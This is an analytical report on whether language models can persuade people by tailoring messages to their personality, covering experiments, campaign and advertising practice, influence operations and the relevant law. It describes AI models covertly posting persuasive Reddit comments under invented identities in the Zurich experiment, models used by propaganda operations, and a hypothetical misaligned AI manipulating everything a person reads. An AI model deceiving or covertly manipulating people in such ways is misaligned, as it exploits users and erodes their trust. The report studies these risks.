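| Stage | Trait perfectly known, versions equally good | r = 0.3, versions equally good | r = 0.3, one version better by m = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads the message in a survey | 16,000 | 4,800 | 1,000 |
| After reach | 8,000 | 2,400 | 500 |
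| After attention | 1,120 | 336 | 70 |
| After a month | 426 | 128 | 27 |
| After counter-messages | 319 | 96 | 20 |

Under the same assumptions, an untailored message that moved opinion by 5 points in a survey would win over about 1,000 people. Tailoring would therefore add about a tenth of that number in the middle column and about a fiftieth in the last.

The attention estimate is the most uncertain. Using the experts' lowest or highest answer would change the estimate of 96 people to 7 or 410. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, about 15% of the models' effect remained after five to ten months. If tailoring faded at the same rate, a campaign run that long before an election would keep about 40 of the extra people.

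The effects of repeated campaign messages don't simply add up. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested an $8.9 million online campaign against Donald Trump in 2020, which showed each person in the treatment group an average of 754 advertisements over eight months. The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout. It raised turnout by an estimated 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by an estimated 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The experiment could not measure whether anyone changed their choice of candidate, and the campaign did not tailor its advertisements to personality. Still, because hundreds of ordinary advertisements had such small effects, one better-fitting message seems unlikely to have a large one.

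Conversations persuade more than short messages do, but few people start them. Chen and colleagues ran advertisements through Meta, Facebook's parent company, that offered a dollar for talking to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisements to a million people would produce about 8,800 conversations. The 0.43 points that personal information added in the large British experiments would then move fewer than 40 extra people, before any of the effect faded. An assistant that people already use every day would not face this obstacle, so reach matters more for chatbots than the accuracy of their profiles.

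### When small effects matter

Researchers who worry about psychographic targeting acknowledge that the effects are small but argue that small effects matter at scale. In presenting the Bristol work, Lewandowsky and colleagues compare a correlation of 0.1 with the effects of antihistamines on a runny nose (r = 0.11) and ibuprofen on pain (r = 0.14). Simchon and colleagues add that elections are often decided by fractions of a percentage point.

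This is right in principle, but even in one of the closest elections in American history, it depends on the assumptions. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. At 96 people per million, tailoring would have won over about 580 voters. If all of them had switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would have changed by nearly 1,200 votes, enough to reverse the result. If one version had been better than the other, the change would have been about 240 votes. With equally good versions and the smaller b of 0.3 for a presidential race, it would have been under 200. Only the first of these changes is larger than Bush's margin, and it assumes that the other side was not tailoring its messages too.

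In a race that close, almost anything could decide the outcome. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that running an above-average advertisement instead of a below-average one could easily do so. An advertisement one standard deviation better than average is about 50% more effective, while tailoring adds about 10% in the middle column of the table. A campaign can find a better advertisement by testing several on random samples of voters, without knowing anyone's personality. Hewitt and colleagues' simulations suggest that a typical Senate campaign should spend about 10% to 13% of its media budget on this testing.

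The argument from cheap advertising is stronger because it doesn't require a close race. Hewitt and colleagues use an estimate of $200 in television advertising for each vote gained. At that price, a $1 million budget gains 5,000 votes, so a 10% improvement is worth $100,000 and a 2% improvement is worth $20,000. Writing the versions with a language model costs next to nothing, so tailoring pays if getting the personality data and checking that the scores work costs less than the improvement is worth. A large campaign that already has the data could profit even from a 2% improvement, but a small one would do better to spend its money on a good message.

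The cost per vote is very uncertain. Chen and colleagues estimate $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising. They assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in their survey, but that the video would have only 1% of its survey effect, the lowest of the experts' estimates. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per vote.

Retailers have an easier task than political campaigns. A customer can buy within minutes, before the effect fades, and a retailer can count sales to see whether tailoring pays. The beauty campaign on Facebook suggested that a retailer doesn't need to change many minds either. But the retailer would still have to find out how much it would have sold with a single good advertisement shown to everyone.

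## Is this kind of targeting in use, and does it show results outside experiments?

Parties, companies and propagandists use language models to write messages, but by late 2026 there was very little evidence that any of them tailored those messages to readers' personalities. The targeting that outsiders can document relies on simpler facts, such as where people live or what they have just asked a chatbot. There is no good public evidence that tailoring by language models has changed the result of an election.

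The table separates uses shown by records or by the users themselves, claims that builders and sellers make about their systems, and uses that the technology would allow.

| User | Documented | Claimed | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Targeting by place, age, sex and interests; chatbots that text voters | That these chatbots win voters over | Messages matched to inferred personality |
| Advertisers | Automatic rewording of advertisements; advertisements chosen from chatbot conversations | Higher sales | Delivery systems that pick up on personality without measuring it |
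| Covert operations | Fake accounts, articles and comments written with models | Psychological profiles of individual targets | Private persuasion that nobody detects |
| Researchers | Replies on Reddit tailored to inferred age, sex and politics | Far more success than human commenters | The same with personality |

### Parties

The broadest evidence on parties comes from Facebook and Instagram. *Who Does(n't) Target You?* (2024) covers 2.5 million advertisements that 54,000 political advertisers ran before 113 national elections in 95 countries, between August 2020 and December 2022. Meta gave the researchers the targeting criteria that advertisers had selected, which its public archive mostly omits. Advertisers most often spent money on advertisements with a single criterion, though they combined criteria more in wealthier countries and under proportional representation.

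*Who Does(n't) Target You?* (Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues, 2023), a presentation of the same research, gives preliminary figures. The categories overlap because one advertisement can use several.

| Criterion | Median share of budget |
|---|---|
| Location | 47% |
| Age, sex and other demographics | 32% |
| Custom and connected audiences, such as a list the party uploads | 16% |
| Interests and behaviour | 15% |

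When parties targeted people by interest, they most often selected politics. They seemed to be reaching mainly their own supporters and people who already followed politics, whereas psychographic targeting is supposed to win over the undecided.

Personality does not appear in the table, but Facebook did not offer it as a criterion. A party that wanted to reach extraverts would have had to select interests that appeal to them, as Matz and her colleagues did, or upload a list of names with scores attached. Either would show up in the data as an ordinary interest or custom audience. The data also show only whom the parties targeted, not whether the wording suited those people. Still, most of the money went on criteria unrelated to personality. *Who Do Parties Target?* (2026), a later chapter on the same elections, contrasts these simple choices with the sophisticated methods that people often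 assume parties use.

Those figures end a month after ChatGPT's release. Two years later, American campaigns still made little use of language models to tailor messages. Simon and Altay's *Generative AI and elections* cites a report on the 2024 election by Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats. The report found that most teams used AI for routine jobs such as drafting emails and organising events. Many staff didn't know how to do more with it.

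Spending on AI-generated political advertisements in the 2026 midterms was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, and 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. But these figures provide almost no evidence of whether the advertisements were tailored. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project find such advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and images that look artificial, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). They would probably miss a plain text advertisement that a model had rewritten for anxious readers, but they would count a single deepfake shown to a whole state.

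Chatbots that text voters come closer to individual tailoring. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) explains that a person usually writes the first message and the model takes over if the voter replies. The model answers questions in the candidate's voice and records what the voter cares about, which the campaign uses to shape later messages. Convos, one of the companies selling this service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 by July 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) adds that some of the chatbots try to change voters' minds as well as record their concerns. The chatbots adapt to what a voter says, which doesn't require a personality score.

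Few voters reply. In a race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, the group Defend Our Courts sent texts from a virtual assistant to more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. It told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. The same share of people started a conversation after seeing Chen and colleagues' advertisements. Vector Political, another seller, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond. Its totals for the year were 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts, though the share of people who responded would be higher if it sent each voter several texts.

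If all 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin had moved opinion by 13 points, as those in the best experiments did, they would have won over about 1,300 people, or 0.1% of those who got a text. This uses the previous section's conversion of 1 person in 100 for each point. Personal information added 0.43 points in the large British experiments, which would account for about 43 of the 1,300.

### Advertisers

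Companies tailor advertisements much more than political parties do, and the large platforms now write some of the text for them. Meta said in January 2025 that more than four million advertisers were using at least one of its generative tools, which can reword an ad or change the background of a picture. Its delivery system then learns which people respond best to which version. Google introduced a similar tool that year that writes headlines to suit a person's search.

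Platforms have also begun to use what people tell chatbots. In December 2025 Meta started using conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements people see, though not in the EU, Britain or South Korea at first. Meta gave the example that someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for hiking boots. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It matched them to the topic of the conversation and could draw on past chats. Google started testing advertisements in AI Mode, its conversational search, in 2025.

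These companies describe a form of interest-based targeting, and none of the announcements mentions personality. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, Jake Teeny, one of the researchers behind the iPhone experiments, thinks feeds matched to each person's tastes, speech and values have not arrived yet, though he expects them to become more realistic.

However, a platform could target personality unintentionally if its delivery system learns to show quiet advertisements to shy people, as Facebook's may have done in the beauty campaign. Advertisers get this targeting for free, and it leaves no personality score for a regulator or researcher to find.

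Outsiders can't easily judge whether any of this increases sales. Advertisers can measure it, but they have little reason to publish what they learn.

### Covert influence operations

The most detailed allegation of tailoring to individuals concerns GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University wrote in the New York Times about a collection of the company's internal documents. By their account, GoLaxy had developed a system that builds profiles of people, including their beliefs and emotional weak points, from their social media activity and uses artificial personas to send them content tailored to those profiles. The documents indicated that GoLaxy had done work on Hong Kong and Taiwan and had files on at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied the account.

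Internal documents are better evidence than a brochure, but they can also contain exaggerations. In one internal report, Cambridge Analytica claimed credit for results that it could not have shown were due to its work. A file on a member of Congress proves that somebody collected data, but not that the politician received a tailored message or believed it.

AI companies have another source of evidence, because they can read what operators ask their models to do. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) draws on OpenAI's first report, from 2024, about covert operations that used its models. None of the five operations in that report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

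In a more recent case, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI said in October 2026 it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign that ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the campaign's claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. But forged documents and local staff are old techniques, and neither depends on knowing anything about individual readers.

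Company reports can cover only the operations that a company has caught using its own models, so they leave out anyone running an open model on their own computers. The reports are good evidence that many operations fail, but they can't show how often the better hidden ones succeed.

### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the clearest documented test of covert tailoring to individuals. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted comments written by language models on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, without telling anyone there. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that makes them reconsider.

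*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a preliminary summary, describes the design. The researchers randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalised replies, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. For the third condition, the researchers trained GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas.

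GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B produced the generic and personalised replies. In every condition the system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a model compared them in pairs until one was left. A researcher checked the text for harmful content, and the reply was posted after a delay of around 15 minutes so it wouldn't look automatic.

| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
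|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Personalisation made little difference. If each group had about 160 posts, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 7 percentage points to a gain of 9 or 10. The profiles contained no personality traits, so the experiment tested the same sort of information that Hackenburg and Margetts used, with a similar result.

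The gap between models and people is far larger, but the human figure includes offhand remarks from anyone who replied, while each of the models' comments had been picked as the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also compared the models with individual members who had commented at least 30 times in a year. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than 99% of these members, and the generic replies had a higher rate than 98%.

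Even that comparison may overstate how persuasive the models were. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478 because they excluded posts that were later deleted. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the success rate among the remaining posts would be too high. Deltas are also given publicly, as a courtesy, by people who have invited counterarguments, and nobody checked whether these people still held their new opinions a week later.

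The models also wrote under false identities, which according to the moderators included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some users may have awarded deltas because of the invented experiences rather than the arguments.

The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Participants had not consented, and the forum bans comments written by AI. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University thought the experiment had damaged the forum, because members could no longer trust that they were arguing with people. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped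 study after backlash* reports that the moderators also complained that the researchers had introduced personalisation without another ethical review.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. The argument about disclosure has some merit, since people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. But other researchers had asked the moderators first, and the moderators said they were happy to help those who did.

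The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but initially defended the project, saying the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit banned all the accounts and threatened legal action. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but that its advice was not binding. By then the researchers had decided not to publish, so the summary has never been peer reviewed and other researchers cannot check the data.

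### Why are there so few visible results?

Experiments give reason to expect more visible effects than this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that models were nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real money for Save the Children. Their paper, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, is an early version of the study in which models also beat elite debaters. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, points out that the donations were fractions of a pound. Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and guesses that current models are somewhere between an average person and an average professional in general persuasive ability.

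The usual explanation for the gap is attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots can change minds but argues that getting people's attention is much harder. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". The response rates from Wisconsin suggest he was right.

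Simon and Altay add that a language model makes tailored messages cheaper to write but not to deliver, since a campaign must still pay a platform to reach each reader. Party strategists also often prefer their own judgement to a model's recommendations. Finally, targeting needs accurate, up-to-date data on each reader, which is harder to get for personality than for age or party.

Tadepalli also argues that the midterm results are evidence that AI persuasion did not work. Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising, so if it had worked, they should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

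This argument is weak. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and they would already reflect any effect the advertisements had before polling. The advertisements also included both deepfakes and ordinary commercials with artificial pictures, so we would learn little about tailored text from their failure.

A more basic problem is that no election result could reveal an effect as small as the previous section's estimate for tailoring, about 100 people in a million, or 0.01%. Even if a campaign randomly split a million voters equally between a tailored message and a generic one, the difference in turnout would have to be about 0.28 percentage points, nearly 30 times the estimate, for the campaign to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The lack of results is good evidence against the idea that language models can swing elections by several points at will, but we can't tell from it whether tailoring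 has a tiny effect or none.

This kind of targeting could be happening on a larger scale than is publicly known, because it can be kept secret. The Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments for four months on a forum whose users like to argue, and they say nobody there raised the suspicion that AI had written them. Companies that sell texting chatbots told NPR that their political clients prefer not to be named.

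But the secrecy of these operations is not evidence that they work. An operation large enough to affect a national vote needs accounts, money and staff, and these tend to leave traces. Cambridge Analytica's memos and GoLaxy's documents both leaked. Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had detected many of the Zurich accounts, though they had commented on only about a thousand posts.

The better reply to the sceptics is that some systems, such as AI assistants, don't have to compete for attention. People open them by choice, tell them what they want and often trust the answers. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, argues that if assistants become the main way people search, shop and get political information, even a small persuasive advantage would give their owners great power. It also notes that people have exaggerated the dangers of every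 new medium.

Tadepalli deliberately leaves out cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations, so the disappointing results of campaign chatbots aren't evidence against this possibility. Simon and Altay considered it, but thought AI companies were unlikely to let political parties deliver targeted messages through their chatbots, partly because many countries would prohibit it. That seems plausible for parties, but shops can already reach users through advertising in AI assistants.

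There is no public evidence that any large assistant slants its answers to suit users' personalities on behalf of an advertiser or a party. Some writers on AI safety worry about a future system that does so for its own ends. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical system that works on a person, their allies and everything they read at once, so that the person could not avoid it. No party, advertiser or propagandist is known to have done anything like that as of late 2026. If an assistant did start slanting its answers to suit users' personalities, outsiders would find it much harder to notice than a political advertisement, because each conversation is private and only the company could compare what the assistant had told different people.

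## Which laws and company rules already limit it?

Existing rules restrict the data used to tailor a message, and sometimes how the message is delivered, much more than how it is written. The European Union has the strictest rules. United States law hardly limits what a political party can do with a personality score, although some AI companies forbid parties to use their models this way.

Three invented cases show where the rules apply. A political party infers which voters are high in neuroticism from their social media posts, and sends them advertisements about burglary that a language model wrote for anxious readers. A shop does the same to sell burglar alarms to its customers. A chatbot remembers that a user has slept badly since a break-in next door, and uses this to sell her an alarm. Every statement in the messages is true, so only the tailoring is in question.

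### Is a personality score sensitive data?

In the EU, all three cases fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's preferences or behaviour, a definition that covers inferring personality.

Anyone who profiles people needs a legal basis, such as their consent. Companies often prefer to rely on a "legitimate interest" in marketing, which doesn't require asking. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Facebook couldn't use this basis for its personalised advertising, partly because users wouldn't reasonably expect it. The shop's customers would hardly expect it to work out how anxious they are, so it would probably need their consent too.

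People can also object to direct marketing at any time, and the sender must then stop using their data for it. This right has no exceptions and covers profiling, but it only helps people who know that someone has profiled them.

Stricter rules apply to "special categories" of data, such as health, political opinions and religious beliefs. Personality is not on the list, but the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data also counts if someone could deduce sensitive information from it. A personality score's status therefore depends on what it reveals. "High in neuroticism" describes an ordinary trait, but "probably has an anxiety disorder" is health data, and so are the posts about panic attacks from which a model might infer either. A party that uses openness scores to guess who leans left is processing political opinions. The court does not appear to have ruled on personality scores themselves,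 so a party or shop could argue that its scores are not sensitive.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Under guidelines that EU regulators endorsed in 2018, choosing an advertisement is not normally such a decision, but it can become one if the advertiser exploits a known vulnerability, for example by repeatedly advertising high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty.

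The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but they are not yet law. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EU governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament had not yet agreed on one.

Regulators can fine GDPR violators up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but they have been lenient with political targeting. In September 2026, Berlin's data protection authority found that four German parties had broken the GDPR in the 2021 election campaign by targeting people on Facebook according to their political interests. noyb, the privacy group that brought the complaints, says the authority reprimanded the parties because they had no legal basis, such as consent. Rijo (2026), in *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook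 targeting*, reports that the authority imposed no fine or ban and that its full reasoning is not public. The decisions came three and a half years after the complaints, and Germany had held another federal election by then.

The European Commission has broken similar rules. Brussels Signal (2024) reports that the EU's data protection supervisor reprimanded it for a 2023 campaign on X that targeted people using data about their political views. These cases ended only in reprimands, even though they were easier than a case about neuroticism would be, because political opinions are explicitly listed as a special category of data.

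### Advertisements on platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) also bars online platforms such as Facebook from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of data, and from showing any profiled advertisement to someone they are reasonably certain is a child. For other profiled advertisements, platforms must tell users the main criteria that determined who would see them.

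The ban on using sensitive data applies even if the user has explicitly agreed, as Pinsent Masons' *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising* explains. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, confirmed this in September 2026. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) state that the ban applies even to data that a platform may lawfully process under the GDPR. The ban also covers inferences. GVZH, a Maltese law firm, gives the example of a platform that infers people's religion from their location.

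If a neuroticism score counts as health data, no platform may use it to show the shop's advertisement. Otherwise, platforms may use it, but only for adults. The shop could also upload a customer list without disclosing that it had selected anxious people. The platform would then have done no profiling itself and couldn't easily discover that the shop had.

In June 2024, after questions from the Commission, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by their LinkedIn groups, because membership can reveal sensitive facts. Most enforcement has concerned other problems. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million for X in December 2025, was partly about its advertising archive. EUbusiness' *Meta 'failing to protect users from scam ads', says EU* (2026) reports that a preliminary finding against Meta on 3 December 2026 concerned fraud. The European Commission's *Study on "Online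 advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the DSA has not yet made it clearer whether the measures large platforms take against harm from their advertising systems are effective.

### Political advertising in the EU

The party faces a much stricter law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It allows a party to use personal data to target or deliver online political advertising only if three conditions are met:

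- The party, or whoever else controls the data, collected it from the voter.
- The voter gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The targeting involves no profiling with special categories of data.

According to the regulation's preamble, a party needs consent even to use posts that a voter has made public. The rules apply to any data that reveals something sensitive, whatever the party calls the category and whether or not the inference is correct, so a party couldn't defend itself by pointing out that its scores are often wrong. It also can't buy scores from a company like Kogan's, because the data must come from the voter.

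Parties may send newsletters to members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, but only if they don't use personal data to select who gets which message. A party that sent its anxious subscribers a different newsletter would lose the exemption.

Even with consent, the party would have to explain alongside each advertisement which groups it targeted, why it chose them, and any use of AI in targeting or delivery. Few campaigns would want to tell voters they were targeted because they seem to worry a lot. But the regulation expressly does not govern the content of advertisements, so the party would not have to disclose that a model wrote the text or that other voters got a different version.

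It is less clear whether a party may use a personality score it inferred from data a voter gave it willingly. The EDPB (2026) was still preparing guidelines on the regulation in March, when it asked advertisers and others how they distinguish permissible personalisation from prohibited profiling. The targeting conditions also apply only to online advertising, so the GDPR alone would govern how a party used personality scores to choose which printed letters to send. A party can also place its burglary advertisement beside news reports about crime without using any personal data.

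Meta and Google stopped accepting political advertising in the EU rather than comply with EU rules on it. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) blames "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty, and says the company stopped delivering these ads on 6 October 2025. Parties therefore lost their easiest way to target voters online, whether or not they tailored ads to personality.

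The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found politicians still advertising on Meta, and Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes how social media companies failed to enforce their rules during Hungary's April 2026 election.

Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) argues that the law went too far by restricting targeting as well as requiring transparency. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political spending on the major platforms before Germany's 2025 election, while the Greens spent about ten times as much, so the companies' withdrawal hurt the AfD's rivals most. This reasonably describes who lost a campaign tool, but it doesn't show that the loss changed any votes. The withdrawal also makes research harder, because studies of how parties target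 voters have relied on Meta's records of political advertisements, and messages sent by email or chatbot leave no such public record.

### When does persuasion become illegal manipulation?

The EU's AI Act could restrict the use of language models to write targeted messages. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. The bans apply whether or not anyone intended harm. Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The fines became enforceable in August 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

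But the thresholds are high. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which draws on the Commission's guidelines, a technique must materially distort someone's behaviour, substantially impair their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant physical, psychological or financial harm.

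Emotional appeals are lawful if they are transparent and accurate. One example of lawful persuasion, according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, is personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms and users' preferences.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Neuroticism is none of these, though a severe anxiety disorder might count as a disability. The ban on manipulative techniques can also cover other psychological weaknesses, so it fits the three cases better.

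The party would probably escape it. Voting for a party because of a frightening advertisement is not obviously a significant harm, and the Future of Privacy Forum observes that political profiling could significantly affect people without reaching that threshold. The shop would probably escape too if its alarms work and cost a normal amount. The chatbot is more likely to be prohibited, because it can press the same worry over many conversations. According to Wiggin, another law firm, the guidelines' examples of potentially prohibited systems include chatbots that exploit individual vulnerabilities to get people to adopt unhealthy habits. Selling a sleepless woman an alarm she can afford is far from that, but repeatedly frightening her into debt would be much closer.

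The small effects found in experiments make the ban harder to apply. If a tailored message persuades people only slightly more than a generic one, a regulator will struggle to show that the tailoring substantially changed a particular person's decision. No known fine has been issued under the AI Act for manipulative advertising.

Amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they add two prohibitions, on sexually explicit deepfakes and child abuse material, neither of which covers persuasion. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments also postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems. These include systems intended to influence how people vote, but not those whose output voters aren't directly exposed to, such as tools for planning canvassing routes.

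From December 2027, providers of AI systems meant to influence how people vote will have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. A party that turns a general chatbot into a tool for winning votes can become its legal provider, with the same duties. The rules will not forbid the party's advertisements.

For the shop and the chatbot, ordinary consumer law may be a bigger obstacle. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from knowingly exploiting a specific misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgement. The break-in next door might count as one. Regulators usually judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, but the Commission's 2021 guidance lets them consider the individual recipient if the practice is highly personalised. The directive also requires the chatbot to make clear that it is selling something. The directive doesn't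 apply to political parties seeking votes.

### United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR, with some changes, after leaving the EU, but it has no equivalent of the EU's regulation on political targeting. Registered political parties may process people's political opinions for campaigning without consent, unless this is likely to cause substantial damage or distress, or the person has objected in writing. This exception does not cover health data, so whether a neuroticism score counts as health data matters in the UK too.

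People in the UK can object to profiling for marketing, as they can in the EU. Tanya O'Carroll, a human rights campaigner, sued Meta to enforce this right, and in March 2025 the company agreed to stop using her data to target ads at her. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which had investigated Cambridge Analytica, supported her argument that targeted online advertising is direct marketing. The ICO also treats political parties' campaign messages as marketing, so parties generally need consent to send them by email or text. It fined the Conservative Party £10,000 in 2021 for sending 51 emails to people who had not agreed to receive them.

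British electoral law requires most online political advertisements to name who is behind them, but not to disclose why a voter was chosen or whether other voters got a different text.

Commercial advertisers have less freedom in what they write than political advertisers. The advertising industry's code forbids advertisements that cause fear or distress without a justifiable reason, which could apply to the shop's burglary advertisement. The code exempts advertisements that aim to influence votes. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for unfair practices, without going to court. The law specifically protects consumers made vulnerable by, for example, their health, credulity or circumstances.

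### United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The FTC can act against commercial practices that are deceptive, or that cause substantial injury which consumers can't reasonably avoid and which the benefits don't outweigh. Its staff warned in 2023 that companies might break the law by using generative AI to steer people into harmful decisions, such as those about money or health. A truthful advertisement for a working alarm would rarely meet either standard. The FTC's powers also don't extend to political campaigning, because they cover only commerce.

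About 20 states have their own privacy laws. California's comes closest to naming psychographic profiling. Its definition of personal information includes inferences used to create a profile of someone's "psychological trends, predispositions, behavior, attitudes". The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask a business for the inferences it holds about them, including those it generated itself. Consumers can also stop a business from selling their data or sharing it for advertising based on their activity across different websites.

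These rights would not stop the shop from using its own sales records to write to its customers. They also generally do not apply to political parties, because California's law covers only businesses and most other states exempt nonprofit organisations.

State laws on AI mostly address other dangers. More than half the states restrict political deepfakes, but those laws don't cover a truthful text about burglary. California forbids deceiving people about whether they are talking to a bot in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It also requires companion chatbots to have safeguards against suicide and self-harm. A chatbot that discloses that it is a machine can comply with these laws and still exploit what it has stored about a user.

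A Utah law addresses the third case. Since 2025, mental health chatbots in the state may not use what a person tells them to decide which product to advertise or to customise how they present an advertisement. If the chatbot with the alarm to sell were offering therapy in Utah, its sales pitch would be illegal, but the law does not cover a general assistant that heard the same story.

The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that robocalls with AI-generated voices generally need the recipient's consent. Text messages need consent only if the sender uses an automatic dialling system, a term the Supreme Court defined narrowly in 2021. This helps explain why campaigns can use chatbots to text so many voters.

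Any stricter law would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts protect political speech most strongly, so a state that banned the party's advertisement would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on political deepfakes, one of them for violating the First Amendment. A ban on truthful messages would be harder to defend than those laws, especially since the evidence suggests that tailoring has small effects.

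Restricting the data might not avoid this problem. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing without the doctors' consent. Sales representatives used the records to adapt their pitches to each doctor. The court ruled against the law because it singled out marketing while allowing others to use the same data. A broad privacy law that applies to every use of personality scores would be easier to defend than one aimed only at persuasion.

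### China

The first case could not arise in China, which has no competitive national elections, but China's rules cover the other two. Its 2021 privacy law requires companies that use automated decisions for marketing to offer either an option that does not target personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, require companies to let users delete the tags that describe them. They also forbid algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots, which included a ban on emotional manipulation.

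### What the companies forbid

AI companies can forbid uses that the law allows, and some of their rules apply to the writing of persuasive messages. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit political campaigning, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and profiling people by their personal traits. Under its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, a model may write political arguments for a general audience, but it should not write ones that exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their views.

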